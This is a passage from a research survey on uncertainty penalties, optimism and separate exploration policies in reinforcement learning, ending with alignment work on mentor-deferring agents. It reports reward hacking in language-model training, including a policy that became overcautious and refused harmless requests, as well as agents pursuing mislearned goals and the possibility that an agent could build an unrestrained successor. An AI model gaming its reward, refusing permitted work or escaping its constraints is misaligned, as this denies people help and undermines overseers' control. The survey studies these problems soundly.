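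A penalty also lets the policy exploit errors in the uncertainty estimate. Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022) point out in *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a heavy penalty steers the policy towards places where the estimate is too low by accident. With a light penalty, the policy exploits overestimated rewards instead, so no weight solves the problem. They left the value estimates unpenalised and limited how far the policy could depart from the recorded behaviour, with a tighter limit on more uncertain actions. At the strictest setting, the agent copies the recorded behaviour, however bad the uncertainty estimates are. Given the same estimates, limiting the policy in this way consistently did better than a penalty. Even with a fixed dataset, uncertainty may work better in a constraint than in the objective.

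Two studies from 2026 show that uncertainty estimates can be misleading in world models, which compress camera images into an internal state and predict how it changes. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) examined one widely used design on four simulated control tasks. When the model started from unfamiliar states, its predicted trajectories drifted back towards familiar ones. An ensemble of five predictors then agreed closely, even though the real system would have been in a different state. When the familiar states were also highly rewarded, the model overestimated returns. In models that use directly measured positions and speeds, disagreement between predictors usually grows with the error.

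Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, opened a sealed room in a maze after training and checked whether uncertainty measures rose there. A score of 0.5 means that a measure is no better than chance at distinguishing the new room from the old ones. On one model, the spread of the prediction scored 0.31 and a full ensemble 0.21, so both measures were usually lower in the new room. Its walls looked like those elsewhere, and the model's predictions about them were equally sharp.

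The paper's own measure tracks how much evidence supports each predicted transition, and scored between 0.77 and 0.96 on four models. The agent converts this measure into a trust value for each step and multiplies the values along an imagined path, so ten steps at 0.9 each leave a trust of about 0.35. In one navigation test, an agent that turned back when trust collapsed reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362. When comparing plans, the agent multiplies each predicted reward by the trust at that point. This makes it cautious about predicted gains, but it also discounts predicted losses, so an uncertain path to a disaster would look less bad than a well-understood path to the same disaster.

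### Penalties in language-model training

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to predict how much people will like a response. With enough training, the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates. This is also model exploitation, usually called reward hacking.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested an uncertainty penalty in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*. Their reward model, PURM, is based on Llama-3.1-8B and outputs a mean and a standard deviation of the reward for each response. They measured a response's uncertainty, u, on a scale from 0 to 1 by how much its reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the reward r minus a penalty λu. GPT-4o-mini judged Qwen2.5-3B's answers to held-out prompts against GPT-4o's, with each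 pair in random order. Before this training, Qwen2.5-3B won 14.6 per cent of comparisons.

| Reward used in training | Highest win rate | Step at which it peaked |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Average of five reward models | 47.0% | 896 |
| Average of five minus a variance penalty | 47.8% | 896 |
| Lowest of five | 50.3% | 896 |
| PURM with λ = 10 | 54.7% | 960 |

With the uncertainty penalty's weight λ set to 0, PURM behaved much like the standard reward model, whose win rate peaked and then fell. The model trained on the standard reward became so cautious that it refused harmless requests. With λ = 50, the policy failed to explore and never settled on a stable strategy. Of the three values, λ = 10 worked best, but it only delayed the decline.

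The table also shows that how well a penalty works depends on its uncertainty estimate. Subtracting the variance of five reward models gave a lower peak than the standard reward. The uncertainty estimate from those five models was about the same on ordinary chat as on unfamiliar mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese, whereas PURM's rose on the unfamiliar material. However, PURM measures uncertainty by how much reward distributions overlap, and two distributions with equal spread overlap less when their means are further apart. A response with an unusually high predicted reward can therefore be rated as more certain, even though it may be the most likely to be an overestimate.

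### When more data will come

The language model in this experiment produced new responses throughout its training, but nobody compared them, so the reward model got no new training data. An agent can therefore keep acting and still be offline with respect to the quantity it is uncertain about. The premise that more data will come requires observations of that quantity and a policy that can change in response to them. Sun and colleagues' setup would have met these conditions if people had regularly rated the most uncertain responses and the researchers had retrained the reward model on the ratings.

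An agent trained on a fixed dataset can sometimes still learn from new data. NEUBAY's agent never explores during training, but it learns after deployment because its policy takes account of what has happened so far. This is useful for slot machines, but much less so for choosing a drug dose that could kill the first patient. An online agent also works from a fixed dataset between rounds of data collection. Buckman and colleagues suggest that many online algorithms do badly with too many training steps per interaction because the policy has time to exploit errors in that data. Pessimism could help here too, though it can also suppress exploration.

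Steier recommends collecting more data before deploying an improved policy if the existing data cover the relevant states poorly. A hospital that follows this advice has to decide where the new records will come from. If it deploys a penalised policy and retrains every year on the results, the pessimism trap returns, because the new records contain no data on the doses that every version avoided.

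## One policy to collect data and another to do the task, 2020 to 2026

A hospital that retrains a penalised policy on its own results falls into the pessimism trap because the same policy treats the patients and determines what the next dataset contains. Since about 2019, researchers in deep reinforcement learning have tried using separate policies to do the task and to collect data. Their agents could collect new data at any time, but the standard algorithms still penalised uncertainty much as offline ones do.

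### The penalty inside standard algorithms

Many algorithms for robot control train two kinds of neural network side by side. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the total reward that follows if the agent takes action a in state s. The actor shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly, so it tends to find the critic's overestimates. Two widely used algorithms, TD3 and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), counter this by training two critics and using the lower estimate. For any two numbers,

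min(Q₁, Q₂) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − |Q₁ − Q₂|/2,

and the last term is the standard deviation of the pair. If the critics give 6 and 10, the agent uses 8 − 2 = 6. The control objective therefore contains a penalty of one standard deviation, even though the agent is online and could test whatever it is unsure about.

Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, named the side effect "pessimistic underexploration". SAC's actor draws its actions from a normal distribution, and training narrows that distribution around the action whose lower estimate is highest. If that estimate is high only because of an error in the critic, the agent has to try actions well away from that one to find out, and a narrow distribution rarely produces them. The direct evidence is thin. Ciosek and colleagues plotted the critic in six randomly chosen states from training runs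 of a simulated four-legged robot, and one of the six showed the problem.

Optimistic Actor-Critic keeps the critic and the learned policy pessimistic but acts with a shifted copy of that policy. The shift is in the direction that increases an upper estimate of an action's value, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. A limit δ on the KL divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much they differ, sets the size of the shift. For a one-dimensional action, the shift is √(2δ) times the policy's standard deviation. On the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, the algorithm scored 5,033 against SAC's 4,586. Using the lower estimate to set the direction instead gave a worse result on this task but made little or no difference on the others.

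Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the best level of pessimism depends on the task. They compared two agents, one that penalised disagreement between its critics and one that used the critics' average. They count the average as optimistic because it still tends to be too high. It worked better for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and worse for Hopper, which has one leg. They also built an agent that chose between the two levels before each episode, favouring a level if reward had improved when using it. This agent scored 13,144 on HalfCheetah and 3,688 on Hopper, against 9,566 and 3,390 for TD3. Some of this gain came from a more detailed critic, which on its own raised TD3's scores to 11,170 and 3,392.

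The agent's preference also changed during training, becoming more optimistic on the humanoid and more pessimistic on Hopper, so a fixed schedule can't fit both. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one such schedule, which starts with an optimistic shift in the actor's objective and lets it decay so that early exploration does not bias the final policy.

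In Moskovitz and colleagues' experiments, one policy both collected the data and did the task, so the results can't show whether optimism helped by producing better data or by removing a penalty that was too strong. With two policies, a designer can set the level of optimism separately for each.

### Two policies, two scores

Seyde and colleagues trained separate acquisition and evaluation policies on simulated robots observed only through camera images. In each round, the acquisition policy controls the robot for an episode, and five models train on the stored results. Starting from stored situations, each model then predicts the reward over a short stretch of simulated behaviour and adds a learned estimate of the reward that would follow. The agent uses the five predicted returns to adjust the acquisition policy to increase μ + βσ and the evaluation policy to increase μ.

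Suppose all five models predict a return of 8 for walking, but 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 for running. The predictions for running have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2.8. With β = 1, the acquisition policy scores running at 8.8 and tries it, while the evaluation policy keeps walking. If the new data move all the predictions for running to about 10, the evaluation policy switches to running. If they move to about 4, both policies walk.

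The σ in this formula measures uncertainty about reward, not about what will happen. The models' predictions may differ on exactly how a robot will fall over, but if they all predict that falling earns nothing, σ is small and the acquisition policy doesn't use trials to explore it. A rival method that gave a bonus for differing predictions of what would happen next scored 35 per cent lower on average.

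To test the value of optimistic data, the researchers set β to zero, so that both policies pursued the mean. Average scores fell by 11 per cent on four tasks from which they had removed the smaller rewards, and by 12 per cent on eight others. The second drop shrinks to about 4 per cent without one task, swinging up a pole on a cart with very sparse rewards, where the score fell from 631 to 192. In an enclosure with a narrow exit and no rewards, the agent with β = 0 could predict that there was no reward anywhere and never check. Optimism seems to matter most when an agent's current behaviour earns no reward. Even a weak bonus can help, since in the runs that used one, β started at zero and grew by only 0.001 per episode, reaching about 0.3 after 300 episodes.

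### Bonuses that never fade

A designer who uses one policy both to collect data and to do the task usually relies on the exploration bonus shrinking as data accumulate. Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Retraining for Online RL*, argue that it rarely shrinks enough within a realistic budget. A common bonus is c/√n for an action that the agent has taken n times in a given state. In one of their examples, a simulated point must get around a wall to reach a goal with a reward of 1. Recorded demonstrations go over the wall, but the path under it is shorter. With c = 5, the agent explores widely enough to find both paths, but an action still earns a bonus of 1 after 25 tries, as much as the goal itself. The policy that maximises reward plus bonus therefore doesn't head for the goal, although the data it collected contain what the agent needs to find the shorter path.

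Their solution, offline retraining, is to train a new policy from scratch on all the data when the interaction budget runs out, using only the task reward and a pessimistic offline algorithm. In two simulated running tasks with rare rewards, the policy trained with an exploration bonus reached the goal in 18 per cent of trials on one task and 37 per cent on the other. The retrained policy reached it in 48 and 98 per cent. On six tasks involving a robot hand or a simulated kitchen, exploring with a bonus and then retraining raised the average score of one existing algorithm from 66.7 to 84.3. With another algorithm the average rose from 65.6 to 75, but scores on two of the six tasks fell.

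Mark and colleagues checked whether the improvement came just from starting afresh, since networks that train for a long time can overfit to their early data. Retraining from scratch with the bonus left in did much worse. They also tracked the average bonus on two tasks. It never fell to zero on either, and it increased on the one with a four-legged robot in a maze.

### Pessimism in the policy that does the task

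With full separation, the retrained policy would follow the best estimate. Mark and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing their offline algorithm with TD3 and training it on the same data. TD3 failed to produce a useful policy on either of the two tasks they tried, and its value estimates grew out of control. They describe TD3 as a standard, non-pessimistic algorithm, but it already applies a mild penalty by using the lower of two critics' estimates, and even that was not enough. Earlier work by Yarats and others suggested that ordinary algorithms can work without pessimism if exploration covers enough of the environment, but the exploration here did not cover enough of such large environments.

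The settings for Optimistic Actor-Critic are consistent with this. Ciosek and colleagues used an automatic search to choose how many standard deviations to subtract in the learned policy's objective, within a range of 1 to 7. The search selected 3.65, along with a bonus of 4.66 for the exploring policy. With a separate policy to explore, the learned policy did best with a penalty several times the usual one. The search couldn't go below 1, so it didn't test the plain mean.

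Nauman and Cygan (2025), in *Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic*, trained two full actor networks. The optimistic one collects data, while the pessimistic one does the task and supplies the values the critic learns from. On 30 simulated movement and manipulation tasks, with ten runs of each, their algorithm matched the best rival's final performance in 60 per cent of the steps. They also removed parts of the design and measured performance on 15 tasks relative to the complete version. The two columns below give the results for different numbers of learning updates per step of experience.

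| Version | 2 updates per step | 16 updates per step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete design | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Optimistic actor does both jobs | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Two actors, no limit on their divergence | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Two actors, no automatic adjustment of optimism or the limit | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The second row is strong evidence for using separate policies to collect data and do the task. Optimism helps the algorithm collect data, but it eliminates almost all of the algorithm's performance when the same policy also has to do the task.

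All three designs use uncertainty in both objectives, as a bonus for the exploring policy and a penalty for the task policy. They avoid the pessimism trap because the penalised policy doesn't collect the data, though they don't fully separate uncertainty from the control objective. A penalty therefore steers an agent away from informative data only when it applies to the policy that collects the data.

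Seyde and colleagues' evaluation policy did well on the plain mean of five models. Averaging reduces the influence of any one model's errors, and the policy also kept receiving new data, whereas Mark and colleagues' retrained policy had to learn from a fixed dataset.

### Data that the other policy can use

A policy that learns from another policy's experience may never get data on the consequences of its own mistakes, a difficulty researchers call the tandem problem. Suppose a robot's exploring policy always takes a corner wide, and the critic wrongly predicts that cutting the corner is faster. The task policy learns to cut it, but because the exploring policy never does, the data never include the collision that would result.

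Performance dropped to 0.42 when the two actors could diverge freely (third row of the table), which suggests how serious this problem can be. Nauman and Cygan therefore set a target for the difference between the actors. The algorithm reduces the optimism and strengthens a penalty on divergence when the actors are too far apart, and does the opposite when they are too similar. This keeps the exploring policy fairly close to the task policy, which limits how far it can look for something better. Mark and colleagues faced a related problem on their hardest tasks, where very few of the recorded steps earned any reward, so they made the retraining algorithm sample the rewarded steps more often.

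The second policy also adds computing time. Nauman and Cygan's algorithm took about 15 per cent longer to run than SAC. Offline retraining requires an extra training run, and its results can be sensitive to the settings. Neither method needs more interaction with the environment, which is usually scarcer than computing time on a real robot.

### Gathering data for a model alone

The exploring policies so far still pursued the task reward as well as a bonus. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, removed the task from data collection entirely, as the proofs on reward-free exploration do. In each episode, their algorithm, OPAX, looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

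Σ log(1 + σ²(z)/s²),

where the sum runs over the steps of the episode and the variables of the state. Here σ(z) is the model's epistemic standard deviation for the state and action z, and s is the standard deviation of the noise. A prediction whose uncertainty is three times the noise contributes 2.3, and one whose uncertainty is a tenth of the noise contributes 0.01.

OPAX plans optimistically because the policy that will reach the uncertain states is not known in advance. At each imagined step, it picks the next state within the model's error bounds that leads to the most information. When a task arrives, an ordinary planner uses the model's mean prediction, so exploration is fully separate from the task. Sukhija and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian-process models with suitable kernels, uncertainty falls to zero everywhere the agent can reach.

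Simulation experiments compared OPAX with H-UCRL, an optimistic learner that explores for one task at a time. OPAX matched H-UCRL on the tasks H-UCRL had trained for and did much better on new ones, such as making a simulated cheetah run backwards. Most of the benefit came from having an exploration objective, since versions that explored where the model was uncertain, but without optimistic planning, did nearly as well on most tasks, while random exploration did considerably worse.

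Language instructions can guide data collection in place of model uncertainty. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) collected data on a real robot arm to train a video model, which predicts what the robot's cameras will show after each action. A vision-language model generated instructions based on the scene, such as "push the object forward", and a general-purpose robot policy tried to carry them out. Unusual wording made the policy behave in more varied ways. The system could run for up to eight hours without supervision.

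Yin and colleagues argue that this kind of play needs no reward design or additional training, and that it produces data closer to what later policies will do than exploration driven by uncertainty does. They compared a model trained on six hours of robot play with one trained on six hours of human demonstrations, using a measure of visual difference. In predicting missed grasps, the play model had an error of 0.066 and the demonstration model 0.080. On successful actions the two were almost equal, at 0.082 and 0.084. The play data helped mainly with failures, which demonstrations rarely contain. When the researchers used the demonstration model to improve a policy, the policy could exploit failures that the model predicted as successes, and its success rate on the real robot fell. Training in the play model raised real success rates by up to 65 per cent.

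These experiments did not include a robot that looked for uncertainty, an approach Yin and colleagues list as future work. The results show that varied data can be enough, but they don't show that uncertainty is a bad guide.

In October 2026, an overlapping group made a more direct comparison in simulation (Bateman, Yin and colleagues, *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*). They studied models that ignore the robot's commands and predict success whatever the robot does. They traced this fault to the data, which they assessed by how much knowing the action helps to predict the next state. If experts always turn left at some point, knowing the action adds no information. If they turn left 95 per cent of the time and right 5 per cent, it adds at most 0.29 bits, and with an even split it adds up to 1 bit. Bateman and colleagues proved that this quantity limits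 how much of the actions' influence a model of any size can capture.

The AIM algorithm rewards a robot for reaching states that are scarce in the dataset and for taking rarely tried actions whose effects are easy to recognise. It calculates this reward from the dataset and does not use the world model's uncertainty. In a simulated manipulation task, a model trained on 3,000 demonstrations plus 500 episodes collected with AIM predicted the movement of the robot's hand as well as one trained on 300,000 expert episodes. In manipulation from camera images, AIM was the only method tested, among alternatives that included several kinds of curiosity bonus, that consistently improved how well the model responded to actions.

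Berger and colleagues, and Wen and colleagues, had already found that uncertainty estimates in such models can be low in unfamiliar places. A rule that collects data where the model is uncertain would miss those places. At least for large video models, AIM and PlayWorld thus cast doubt on the half of the separation position that favors using model uncertainty to choose data. They give no reason to put uncertainty back into the task objective.

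### Who takes the risk

A separate exploring policy can still cause accidents. If it has one in every 1,000 runs and the task policy has one in every 100,000, then 10,000 exploratory runs cause as many accidents as a million task runs. In a simulator these accidents do no harm, and all the experiments in this section except PlayWorld's were simulated.

In *Tiered Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) considered assigning the risk to people who accept it. When a new medical treatment appears, volunteers may be willing to try it while other patients prefer something proven. In the simplest version, each volunteer gets the treatment whose estimated success rate plus a margin for uncertainty is highest, and each cautious patient gets the one whose estimate minus the same margin is highest. Both policies learn only from the volunteers' results.

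The volunteers' policy soon gives most of them the best treatment, so the margin on that treatment becomes small and its lower estimate rises above the others. From then on, the cautious patients get the best treatment too. Their total regret stays below a fixed limit however many patients follow, whereas the regret of any learner with a single policy grows at least logarithmically with the number of patients. The volunteers do almost as well as they would have without the cautious group.

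The fixed limit can be large. If the better of two treatments succeeds 10 percentage points more often, the proof rules out mistakes in the cautious group only after about 20,000 volunteers have received the better treatment. For a difference of 30 points, the number is fewer than 2,000. Huang and colleagues also proved that the split has no worst-case benefit if the difference can be arbitrarily small, because the treatments can then be too similar for even the best possible data from the volunteers to identify the better one in time. The analysis also assumes that both groups respond to treatment in the same way, which may be false if the volunteers are younger or more seriously ill than the cautious group.

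Many machines have no volunteers to learn from. Limiting how far the exploring policy can depart from the task policy gives some protection, and Ciosek and colleagues suggest that their limit makes disastrous actions less likely. But a small difference between the policies can still cause damage, as when a slight change in steering is enough to hit a wall. PlayWorld's robot had fixed limits on its joints and workspace, which work well for an arm bolted to a table but would be harder to specify for a car.

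The agent can also reverse the roles, acting pessimistically while it learns the value of a greedy policy. This makes data collection safer, but the agent may never try the actions the greedy policy would choose, so the greedy policy's errors go uncorrected and the pessimism trap returns. ActSafe instead keeps a policy that explores where uncertainty is high and adds a pessimistic limit on where it may go.

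## Pessimistic ideal agents and deference to a mentor, 2020 to 2026

A pessimistic limit on exploration requires a designer who can define harm in advance. Research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend, often doesn't assume that this is possible. Some of this research studies idealised agents in worlds with traps, which are mistakes that nobody can undo, including kinds the designer never thought of. Most of these agents are far too slow to run, but proofs about them show what an exploration rule can and can't guarantee.

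### Why a thorough explorer destroys itself

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped the usual assumption that an agent can recover from every mistake. They considered agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. Their modest standard of success, asymptotic optimality, requires the value of the agent's policy to approach, over time, that of the best policy available from the agent's current situation. An agent in a trap can meet this standard because the best policy from there is poor too.

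Even this standard is dangerous. They proved that, for any event, an agent that meets the standard will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so restricted that it no longer has any real chance of destroying itself.

The proof depends on the agent having to try everything. If it gives up on a lever after 50 pulls, its experience still fits a world in which the fifty-first pull brings maximum reward forever. In that world it would miss the best policy, so an agent that succeeds in every computable world can't stop at 50 pulls, or at any other number. The same reasoning applies to every computable plan of action in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If one such plan has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent on each attempt, the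 agent has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500 attempts. The proof assumes that the real world offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

This result is a serious problem for full separation. Two of the agents that Cohen and colleagues reviewed explore whenever they expect to gain enough information, much as they would under full separation, and the theorem applies to both. It does not apply to SafeOpt, because SafeOpt's guarantee covers only the best option it can safely reach.

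An agent that maximises expected reward may eventually stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, one action always pays 0.5 per step. The other pays nothing until some unknown date and 1 per step afterwards, and the agent assigns a probability of one half to that date never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the first step is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, the chance that it will ever pay is 1 in 103, and another attempt is worth at most 0.46. The agent therefore never tries again, and won't find out if the date does come. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable in light of their theorem. Like Rothschild's seller, the agent stops because the expected benefit of more information is smaller than the reward it would give up to get it.

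Their own agent, Mentee, explores by handing control to a mentor, either a human or a trusted program. It hands over more often when it expects to learn more from what the mentor does. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over. The mentor has to avoid disaster, but doesn't have to be an expert or recognise danger. For example, a pilot who wouldn't recognise a certain manoeuvre as fatal may still never fly it, because it is too complicated to stumble on.

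When Mentee acts for itself, it maximises plain expected reward, and it leaves exploration to the mentor. This comes close to fully separating model uncertainty from the control objective, but nothing in that objective stops Mentee from taking an untested action that its model overrates.

How often an agent has to ask for help depends on how easily it can learn from the answers. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proved that, in general, an algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, the rate of asking and the regret can both approach zero as the run gets longer. Regret here concerns the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, which is the product of the chances at each step. A risk of 0.1 per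 cent per step leaves a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that total regret must therefore shrink towards zero with longer runs, whereas ordinary learning theory lets it grow provided the average per step shrinks.

### Pessimism about unknown unknowns

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, put uncertainty into the objective itself. At each step, their agent ranks its world-models by how probable they are given its experience. It takes the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. It then follows the policy π that achieves

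max over π of min over ν in M of V(π, ν),

where M is the set of models it has taken and V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of π if model ν is true.

Suppose the agent has three models and two plans, with these values:

| | Model A (probability 0.90) | Model B (0.07) | Model C (0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar plan | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New plan | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

With β = 0.8, the agent considers only model A and chooses the new plan, as a certainty-equivalent agent would. With β = 0.95, it also considers model B, but the new plan still scores higher than the familiar one, 0.6 to 0.5. With β = 0.98, it considers all three models, scores the new plan at 0, and stays with the familiar plan, although the new plan's average value is 0.85.

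The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be any such event that the agent's models are able to detect. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own choice is at most

(1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is a constant that depends on E. The proof uses a second model, identical to the true one until E happens, after which every reward is zero. No experience can distinguish the two before E happens, so the second model stays in the set M if β is close enough to 1. Any plan that causes E at once then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent chooses something else. If every plan has a worst-case value of zero, it hands control to its mentor.

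The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it. This is the strongest argument in this literature for putting uncertainty in the objective, because a separate safety limit requires somebody to specify what it limits. But the protection may require extreme pessimism. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires β to be within one ten-millionth of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while before the agent takes over, which would raise the probability of the true model.

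The theorem does not distinguish harmless new events from harmful ones, so a very pessimistic agent falls into the pessimism trap by design. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that "pessimism discourages exploration" and introduce the mentor for that reason. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and works out how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor acts. The less the agent knows about a promising mentor, the more often it draws favourable models and hands over control.

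This design resembles those in which an optimistic policy collects data for a pessimistic one, except that a trusted mentor does the exploring. The agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. A pessimistic agent can therefore do more than imitate its mentor, but the proofs don't establish how fast it learns. They also assume that the agent's model classes include both the true world and the true mentor. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

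### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that is similarly cautious without a worst-case calculation. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. The agent maximises ordinary expected reward. After a long run of good rewards, a new scheme could improve its rewards only slightly but, as far as the agent knows, could bring a reward as low as −L.

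Suppose L = 1,000, and the agent expects a reward of 0.8 per step from what it already does. A new scheme would give 1 per step if it worked and −1,000 if it failed. The agent rejects the scheme unless the chance of failure is below about 1 in 5,000. If the worst reward it considered possible were 0, it would accept a failure chance of up to 20 per cent.

Two conditions hand control to a mentor:

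1. If the expected value of the agent's best plan falls to −1 or below, a mentor acts for that step.
2. At random times, a randomly chosen mentor acts for a longer stretch. When the agent is in control at step t, this happens with probability t^(−1/3), and the stretches slowly get longer.

The first condition limits the danger, as falling back to a safe prior policy does in robotics, and the second gives the agent experience it wouldn't seek itself.

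Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3) over T steps. As with asymptotic optimality, the comparison starts from the agent's current situation. They also proved that the first condition applies only a limited number of times on average, so the agent eventually makes nearly all decisions itself.

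The eventual behaviour can take a long time to appear. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the schedule used in the proof, a random stretch lasts about 230 steps around the millionth step, and mentors are still in control about 70 per cent of the time. After a trillion steps, they are in control about 4 per cent of the time. The performance bound also contains the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). With L = 1,000, this term alone exceeds the largest possible shortfall until T passes about 10²⁰, so before then the bound guarantees nothing, although actual performance could be much better.

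The safety guarantee applies to any event that a short computer program can recognise. If the shortest such program has K bits and L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent never causes the event by its own choice until a mentor has caused it. The prior includes worlds in which the event triggers a reward of −L forever, and it gives more weight to simpler events. If L is large enough, even a tiny weight brings the expected value below −1, so a mentor takes over. The agent may need more than one precedent before it causes the event itself; if L is 1,000 times the required minimum, it needs at least 36.

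Each additional bit in the description of an event doubles the L needed to guard against it, and the performance bound worsens at least with the square of L. Guarding against complicated disasters therefore greatly weakens the performance guarantee. This agent's advantages over Cohen and Hutter's are a known learning rate, support for several mentors, and a safety bound that doesn't depend on how complicated the world is.

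Both proofs assume that the mentors never cause the disaster themselves. The Golden Handcuffs agent also isn't computable, so nobody can run it exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that it can't achieve anything that would itself be a new event beyond its mentors' abilities. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

This agent is cautious because it averages over worlds that include a disaster, as Schneider's pole-balancing planner did, and not because of a separate penalty. If the prior contains large enough losses, uncertainty therefore affects the agent's decisions even when the objective has no explicit uncertainty term.

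### The price of guarding against a trap

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* uses a two-armed experiment to show how much reward an agent gives up by planning for the worst case. One arm yields a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the agent has nothing else to learn. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of yielding −1,000.

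The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm gives more reward but none to whether the world is risky, and it chooses the arm with the best worst case. The greedy Bayesian agent assigns a prior probability to the world being risky and maximises expected reward. A third agent uses Thompson sampling, drawing one possible world from its beliefs at each step and acting as if that world were real.

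| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
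| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, worst-case planning had no advantage over planning with an accurate prior. It helped only when the alternative was a badly wrong prior, which led to a catastrophe in about two-thirds of runs. So a designer who has no idea how likely traps are might well accept the drawbacks of worst-case planning.

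The infra-Bayesian agent's pessimism leads to high regret when most worlds are safe. Its median regret is 39.6, and choosing the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4 per step. The regret figures fit runs of 100 steps, so the agent typically chose the worse arm in 99 of them, which is an almost pure case of the pessimism trap. The greedy agent's median regret of 0.4 doesn't reflect the rare risky world. If one world in a hundred is risky and has a regret of about 610, the greedy agent's average rises to roughly 6.5, still about a sixth of the infra-Bayesian agent's.

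The trap in this experiment is also milder than those in the theorems, because an agent that hits −1,000 keeps playing and can learn from the loss. None of the agents had a mentor, so the results don't show how much of the 39.6 a few demonstrations could have saved.

### Who does the exploring

In all these designs, someone has decided in advance how exploration works. Around 2020, alignment researchers debated whether exploration belongs to the agent or to the process that trains it. An agent explores within an episode when its policy gathers information that helps with the current task, as when a game-playing program checks an opponent's strength before attacking. Exploration across episodes comes from the training algorithm, which adds random actions or a bonus for novelty so that later versions of the policy will do better. Standard training rewards only what happens within an episode,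 so a designer has to add exploration across episodes deliberately. This can lower the reward in the current episode; for example, a self-driving car might crash to provide data about crashes.

One side of this debate concluded that research on safe exploration is about making exploration across episodes less harmful. It also warned against leaving exploration to the agent's own judgement, because an agent that explores to serve a wrongly learned goal becomes more capable without correcting that goal. Suppose a designer wants an agent to reach the exit of a maze, but a green arrow always stood at the exit during training and the agent learned to head for the arrow instead. In a larger maze with the arrow elsewhere, the agent will get better at finding arrows but has no reason to test whether the exit was the real goal.

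This supports separation, since a data rule that the designer controls can gather evidence the agent wouldn't seek. Opponents replied that an agent uncertain about its goal would have a reason to investigate it, because the answer would help it choose. They argued that such an agent needs a suitable probability distribution over possible goals, but no separate exploration rule. Supporters of separation answered that nobody knows how to choose that distribution, or how to check that a trained network reasons this way.

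Another objection was that the line between the two kinds of exploration may not last. People learn continuously, without episodes, and future agents may too. A designer could then judge the whole learning process by its total regret. If a catastrophe would outweigh all other losses, any process with low regret must be safe as well as informative. But the theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter shows that an agent without help can't achieve low regret in every world with traps.

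### Learning the goal while acting

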